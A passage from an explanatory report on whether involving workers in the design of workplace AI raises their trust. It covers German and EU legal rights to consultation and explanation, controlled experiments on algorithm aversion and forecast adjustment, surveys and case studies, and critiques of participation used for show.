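Taking part in design can increase workers' trust most directly by making the system fit their work better. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that frontline users can improve performance and notice risks that developers miss, for example in logistics and clinical decision support. If nurses get developers to correct misleading labels, the alerts improve for everyone on the ward, including colleagues who took no part in the design, so any extra trust is at least partly deserved.

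A sense of control could also raise trust, since people tend to accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it. This can happen even if their input did not affect the system's accuracy. An employer could exploit this by consulting workers only about trivial matters, but workers who notice may trust the employer less.

People who take part also learn how the system works and where it fails, which could raise or lower their trust. One WeBuildAI participant had doubted that an algorithm could handle complex decisions, but trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how his models were built and performed. Another learned that the charity's staff gave less weight to poverty than she did. She still considered the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less.

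Finally, workers may trust a system because respected colleagues helped to build it. This was one of the reasons allocators at the fashion company Tapestry accepted advice from a model they couldn't understand. A colleague's endorsement can influence hundreds of people who had no part in the design, whereas control and first-hand knowledge are mostly limited to those who took part. The endorsement is useful evidence if the colleague tested the system properly and was free to criticise it, but weak evidence if managers picked her because she was enthusiastic.

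### Legal rights to a say

Where employees in Germany have elected a works council to represent them, the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to technology that is capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers a great deal of workplace software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay a system and win conditions but can't veto it outright.

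A 2021 reform required employers to inform and consult works councils about plans to use AI, and made it easier for councils to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Councils' stronger right, to withhold agreement, still depends mainly on whether a system monitors workers. A council can use it to stop managers from judging nurses by their overrides of alerts, but has no equivalent power over the alerts' accuracy.

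The EU's AI Act mostly gives workers a right to be informed. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include many that select applicants, allocate tasks or assess staff. The duty protects workers who are managed with the help of AI more than those who are advised by it, such as a nurse who receives alerts about patients.

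Employers do not have to comply with this duty yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Systems already on the market by the later date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The Omnibus also moved AI built into machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into separate machinery rules, so a factory worker may not have the same right to be told about it.

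Workers' right to explanations is less clear. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions an employer makes using a high-risk system's output, even if a manager makes the final decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rider whose app cuts her shifts might qualify.

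The amended timetable, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, does not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which on its wording has applied since 2 August 2026. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Workers who demand an explanation before then may face a dispute about whether the right has any effect yet.

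Employers originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. This duty was already in force but is now weaker. Employers have to take measures to support this knowledge, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and Cuatrecasas notes that the law does not require anyone to reach a particular level. Training could help workers take part in design, but the Act does not give them a role in it.

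### When the employer buys a finished language model

The print workers in the UTOPIA project could influence a tool before it was built. A firm that buys a chatbot gets a model that somebody else has already trained, and its staff usually can't see or change the training data. The supplier may also update the model without asking.

The decision whether to buy then matters more, because workers have less chance to correct a poor choice later. They can still influence which tasks the model does, which company documents it can search, its standing instructions and which outputs a person must check. They can also negotiate over who may read the records of their conversations with it. German law may not help with this in every case. In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from allowing ChatGPT. Staff used it in a browser through their own accounts,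 so the employer could not monitor their use.

Workers can also write the tests for an AI system. Insurance clerks could collect 60 old claims, including awkward ones they remember getting wrong, and agree on the right answers. The firm could try each product on these claims before buying, and test its chosen product again after every update. Even a product that got all 60 right could still be wrong on up to 5% of similar claims, but the clerks would learn from any failures what to watch for. The Institute for Work & Health also recommends testing high-risk prompts, such as questions about hazards, where a wrong answer could lead to an injury.

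Some employers can adapt the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or on people's preferences. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which most participants slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to the original's. Two people who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. Two people are too few to prove much, but staff who join a firm later may not share the priorities that earlier colleagues built into its model.

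*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests assembling systems from models that different groups contribute, and letting these models vote, as in WeBuildAI. The researchers have not built the voting part, and they assembled and ran the systems themselves.

To influence the underlying model, workers need a way to reach its supplier. Dobrygowski and Moschos, in *Why workers must be at the centre of the digital trust agenda*, describe a partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, meant to pass workers' views directly to developers. They also describe councils at the software company Salesforce that involve employees in decisions about using AI. They give no example of a product that either arrangement changed, so it is hard to tell whether workers are shaping these systems or only being consulted.

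## Whether taking part raises trust and use

Taking part in design might raise workers' trust by improving the system, giving them a sense of control, teaching them how it works or winning their colleagues' endorsement. Co-design projects combine these effects. Experiments can separate them, but they usually give people a much smaller role, such as permission to adjust a forecast.

### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

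Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether the aversion to algorithms they had documented a year earlier would fade if people had some control. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. Most participants first chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

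Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

In a second study, with 816 online workers, the researchers varied how far people could move each forecast.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
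|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

Letting people change the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles attracted almost as many of them as letting them change the forecasts by 10, even though a change of 2 does little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. Participants learned nothing more about how the model worked, so a sense of control probably drew them. The effect also applied to human forecasts. In a further experiment, the share who chose another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when participants could adjust them, and the share who chose an algorithm's rose from 46% to 69%.

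The third study looked at how 818 people responded after using the model and seeing their results. Those who had been free to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied. For the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had been required to accept its forecasts. Control may not be the whole reason, because only the people who adjusted forecasts also found out how well their own judgement had done.

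Second-round forecasts were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles among people who chose to make limited adjustments to the model's forecasts, 20.3 among those who chose unlimited adjustments, and 24.5 among those who relied on themselves. The model's unadjusted forecasts were off by 18.2. Adjustments often made individual forecasts worse, but the option to make them led people to use a model that forecast better than they did. That option might also persuade people to adopt a poor model, but these experiments could not show whether it does.

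### A say in how the algorithm works

*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared changing an algorithm's output with helping to design the algorithm, among 157 German students who forecast a share price. The price depended on four known factors and chance. Before starting, students chose between their own forecasts and a computer's. One group could adjust the computer's forecasts by up to €5, on an average price of about €100. Another could decide once how much weight the computer gave to the mood of the market, one of the four factors.

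| What students could influence | Chose the computer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Its forecasts | 69% |
| Its design | 58% |

The rise from 44% to 58% was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference is from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of 33, so a say in design could have had no effect or a large one. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that influence over the output works better than influence over the design, but the 11-point gap between those two groups could also be due to chance.

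The students' part in the design was also close to trivial. They chose among four settings for a factor they knew was weaker than the other three factors, and their choice hardly changed the computer's accuracy. A nurse who gets developers to correct misleading labels has a much better reason to trust the result.

Involvement can also lower trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported in 2020 that asking users for feedback on a machine-learning system reduced their trust in it and how accurate they thought it was. One likely reason is that people looking for mistakes to correct notice more of them, which leaves them better informed if the mistakes are real.

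### Vending machines in Tokyo

Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested the effect of giving workers a say in an algorithm's inputs while they did their ordinary jobs. The workers chose the products for a company's drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, an algorithm recommended a selection for every machine, then updated its estimates using that week's sales. In one version of the experiment, workers first predicted how new products would sell, and the algorithm used their predictions as its starting point.

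Using workers' own predictions made them only slightly more willing to follow the algorithm's advice, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). On average, workers did not follow the advice, and revenue did not rise, although simulations had suggested it could.

Even that slight effect has more than one explanation. Suppose the algorithm expects a new iced tea to sell 10 bottles a week and the worker expects 30. If the algorithm starts from her figure, it may recommend the tea, which she would have stocked anyway. She now appears to be following the algorithm, although her decision hasn't changed. The workers may also have felt more in control, or have judged correctly that advice based on local knowledge was better. Workers would appear equally willing to follow the algorithm in all three cases, but only the last should please the employer.

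Workers said they didn't follow the advice mainly because it meant extra work, according to another HKUST summary. Changing the products in a machine presumably takes longer than refilling it. Asking workers to predict sales doesn't reduce that work. Letting them help decide how often the algorithm recommends a change might have helped more. For example, they could have asked for it to recommend a change only when the expected extra sales were worth ten minutes of a worker's time.

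High-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the advice, but also more likely to follow it once it used their predictions. This suggests that asking for input matters most with the people who have most to contribute. But Kawaguchi did not randomise who was a high performer, so something else about these workers may explain the difference. Workers who did adopt the algorithm avoided using it on the busiest machines, which would have limited the harm from bad advice, so they may in effect have been running low-risk pilots.

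### Saying that people were involved

Workers may trust a tool they had no part in designing if someone they respect helped design it. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues tested this in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024), where almost 1,500 participants estimated the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received no advice. Others received an algorithm's estimate and were told either that it came from a statistical model or that it also included the views of five people who knew the city's housing market.

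Mentioning the experts made participants give the algorithm's advice more weight, especially if they earned a fixed amount. In that group, the weight of advice rose by about 0.05, so someone whose first estimate was $40 away from the algorithm's would move about $2 further toward it. Among participants paid for accurate estimates, mentioning the experts made almost no difference. Performance pay alone had a larger effect, raising the weight by about 0.09. Mentioning the experts had no clear effect on accuracy.

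In a follow-up survey, 1,516 people rated how credible such an algorithm would be. They gave it about 6 out of 10 whether the experts' views counted for half of the estimate or a fifth, and whether the experts or the algorithm had the last word. This suggests that people pay little attention to how much influence the experts have. The survey had no version without experts, so it can't show how much credibility they added.

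A field experiment on financial advice by Yang and colleagues had a similar result. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that customers trusted AI-based advice more, and were more likely to take it, when a human adviser was involved. The difference was greatest for risky investments. Customers found the advice more appealing when it came with a person, although they did not think the adviser had improved it and its quality was much the same.

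If simply saying that people were involved can raise reliance, an employer could get part of the benefit of co-design without doing any. It could invite two nurses to one meeting and announce that nurses had helped to design the system. A rise in use after a real co-design project is therefore weak evidence that the project improved anything, because the announcement might have had the same effect. Employers can address this by telling workers what their colleagues changed. Unlike "designed with nurses", a statement such as "Nurses on your ward tested 200 alerts and had the threshold raised" gives a sceptical colleague something to check.

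### Whether workers' input improves results

Trust is easiest to justify when it comes from a better system, and one field experiment shows that workers' input can improve results. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied a US car-parts chain where an algorithm decided how much stock to hold. For some products the algorithm worked alone, and for others merchants could first adjust the forecasts that went into it. The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Adjustment raised profit by 4.92% on average.

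Dietvorst and colleagues' participants often made forecasts worse, but they had no information that the model lacked. The merchants probably did, since their changes improved forecasts most for new products, which had little sales history for an algorithm to use. Kesavan and colleagues set out when such changes help. If *e* is the algorithm's error and *a* is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the final error, which measures how widely errors spread around their average, is

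Var(*e* + *a*) = Var(*e*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*e*, *a*)

The covariance, Cov(*e*, *a*), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their adjustments also vary for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's errors, and this adds noise. Adjusting therefore reduces the spread of errors only if

Cov(*e*, *a*) < −½ Var(*a*)

In the experiment, Var(*a*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and subtracted 4,130 (twice 2,065), a net reduction of roughly 1,770. Noise cancelled more than half of the benefit of what the merchants knew. A merchant with useful knowledge can therefore still make forecasts worse if she also changes many that were already right.

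About 97% of the net benefit came from the fifth of products that earned the most gross margin. Adjustments reduced profit on some of the less profitable products. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, regardless of how much those products earned. The company could probably have kept all the benefit, and saved merchants a great deal of work, by asking them to review only the most profitable 30%.

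Kesavan and colleagues reported results on profit and forecast accuracy, but not on whether merchants trusted the algorithm more. Adjusting forecasts is also a narrower role than designing the system. The argument for involvement has two steps: involvement improves a system, and the improvement earns trust. The experiment still supports the first step.

In the same special issue, Flicker asked managers for forecasts, then used software to correct the forecasts for the managers' usual biases before deciding how much to order. Across eight experiments, this did better than either the managers' own orders or an algorithm alone. The result suggests that workers should contribute what they know but need not make the final calculation.

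Krakowski and colleagues adapted an AI's role, along with training, incentives and decision rights, to how individual salespeople at a multinational drug company preferred to think. The salespeople performed better when the arrangement suited them, but unadapted AI could leave them doing worse than before, partly because it caused confusion about roles. The researchers did the adapting, so this is evidence for fitting AI to workers rather than for letting workers design it. But employers often can't find out what suits staff without asking them.

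### Reviews, surveys and case studies

Evidence about involvement in whole projects is plentiful but weaker. In *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), Jun He and William King combined 82 studies of users who took part in developing computer systems. They found participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial", with larger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They suspect that attitudes improved largely because academics and consultants had emphasised participation so much.

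He and King suggest that an employer who wants acceptance should aim for users to feel personally involved, while one who wants better results should use participation to give developers knowledge they lack. These goals can call for different meetings. A ward-wide discussion may make many nurses feel involved, but an afternoon with the two who know the patient records best may improve the model more.

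Other reviews disagree about how strong the evidence is. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development and System Success* (2009) examined 28 studies and concluded that involvement matters to success. *A Critical Review of the Role of User Participation in IS Success* examined 46 and found the relationship between participation and success unclear. Much of this research concerns conventional software, which does what its designers specify. Users who help design an AI system can't be as sure that it will behave as they asked, because it learns from data.

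In 2022, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology tended to report better effects of AI on their performance and working conditions.

This pattern could arise even if consultation had no effect. Well-run firms may be more likely to consult staff, and also to choose good software, train people properly and keep their promises about jobs. Suppose there are 100 well-run firms and 100 badly run ones, all the same size. Whether or not anyone consulted them, 70% of workers in the well-run firms trust the AI, compared with 30% in the badly run firms.

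| | Firms that consult | Firms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms (70% trust the AI) | 80 | 20 |
| Badly run firms (30% trust the AI) | 20 | 80 |
| Average share of workers who trust the AI | 62% | 38% |

In this example, a survey would find trust 24 percentage points higher in firms that consult, even though consultation has no effect. Trust can also lead to consultation, since managers may find it easier to consult staff who already like the technology. And if the same person answers both questions, a generally contented worker may both remember more consultation and report more trust.

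*Mind the AI trust gap* (Davison, 2026) reports figures from the Top Employers Institute, which certifies companies for how they treat staff. Only 38% of these companies involve employees in discussions about AI. Companies with better staff engagement and retention were more likely to involve employees in discussions of AI ethics. But these companies probably differ from others in many other ways, so the figures don't show that involvement improved engagement or retention.

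Davison also describes the telecoms company Vodacom, which trained staff from departments such as finance and legal to build their own AI tools within set limits. The company credits 531 employees with 658 automated or data-driven processes, worth R18 million in total, or about R27,000 each before counting the time staff spent building them. The example shows that employees can do much of the design themselves, but it includes no comparison with specialist-built tools and no measure of trust.

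San Francisco officials used an interactive tool to explore thousands of possible school timetables. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* credits the resulting schedule with saving $5 million a year and making the people affected more satisfied. Officials could see what they would give up by favouring one aim over another, which may have helped them defend the outcome. But one district isn't enough to tell how much of the satisfaction came from the process and how much from a better timetable.

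None of these studies, including WeBuildAI, randomly assigned workers to an AI system that staff had helped to design or to one that developers had built alone. Gubaydullina and colleagues came closest, but they studied students and a single design choice. A company with 60 warehouses could run a fuller test by dividing them into three groups of 20. The first group would get a system that developers had built alone, the second a system designed with staff from other warehouses, and the third a system designed with their own staff. Comparing the first two groups would show whether staff input made a better system, and comparing the last two would show what workers gain from taking part themselves, although a system designed with local staff may also fit local conditions better.

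### Participation for show

Critics of participatory AI doubt that it gives people much influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look fair. They also point out that much participation is unrecognised work. People who label images or correct a system's output improve someone else's product, often for little or no pay. A nurse who attends design meetings after her shift is in a similar position.

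In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly argue that powerful organisations can co-opt participation, and that including more people doesn't by itself give them power. For example, managers may sign the contract for the software before they ask staff how an alert should look. Volunteers may also be unrepresentative. If design meetings are in the afternoon, nurses who work nights will be missing, even though they may have fewer doctors to call when an alert goes off.

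The experiments give these critics some support. Letting people change a forecast by 2 percentiles persuaded almost as many to use it as letting them change it by 10, and mentioning experts made people rely on the system more without any clear gain in accuracy. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers study giving users only the illusion of control, since real adjustments can make forecasts worse. This would lower algorithm aversion, but workers would be relying on the system for a reason unrelated to its quality. Irlenbusch raises the same concern about a field experiment on privacy, in which people agreed to more uses of their data after getting consent forms that were clearer and gave them more control. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them.

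However, workers' influence can be real even when it is limited. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins could not veto the sepsis system TREWS, but they changed when it sent alerts. The merchants at the car-parts chain had no say over whether to use an algorithm, but their adjustments still raised profit. Employers can also meet some of the objections cheaply by holding meetings in paid working time and choosing participants from every shift. They can also publish what staff asked for and what the developers did about it, so that everyone can see if the consultation changed nothing and was only for show.

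Those measures don't address the objection about power over deployment. Birhane and colleagues describe one project in which participants did have that power. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech-recognition tools from recordings made by its own community, and kept control of the recordings so that outside companies could not simply take them. Few employees have such control, because their employer usually owns both the data and the system.

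Workers with enough bargaining power have imposed limits on AI at work. US film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that followed, writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to. The writers won these terms through collective bargaining, backed by the power to stop production, rather than in a design workshop.

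Workshops can also lead people to question whether to use AI at all. Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops on models that predict which children are at risk, with 35 people who worked in the US child welfare system or had experienced it as families. Participants feared that the models would make existing problems worse, and suggested alternatives that used little or no technology. The workshops did not raise trust in the models, but an agency can investigate such objections before it buys one, when changing course is much easier than after caseworkers have begun to rely on it.
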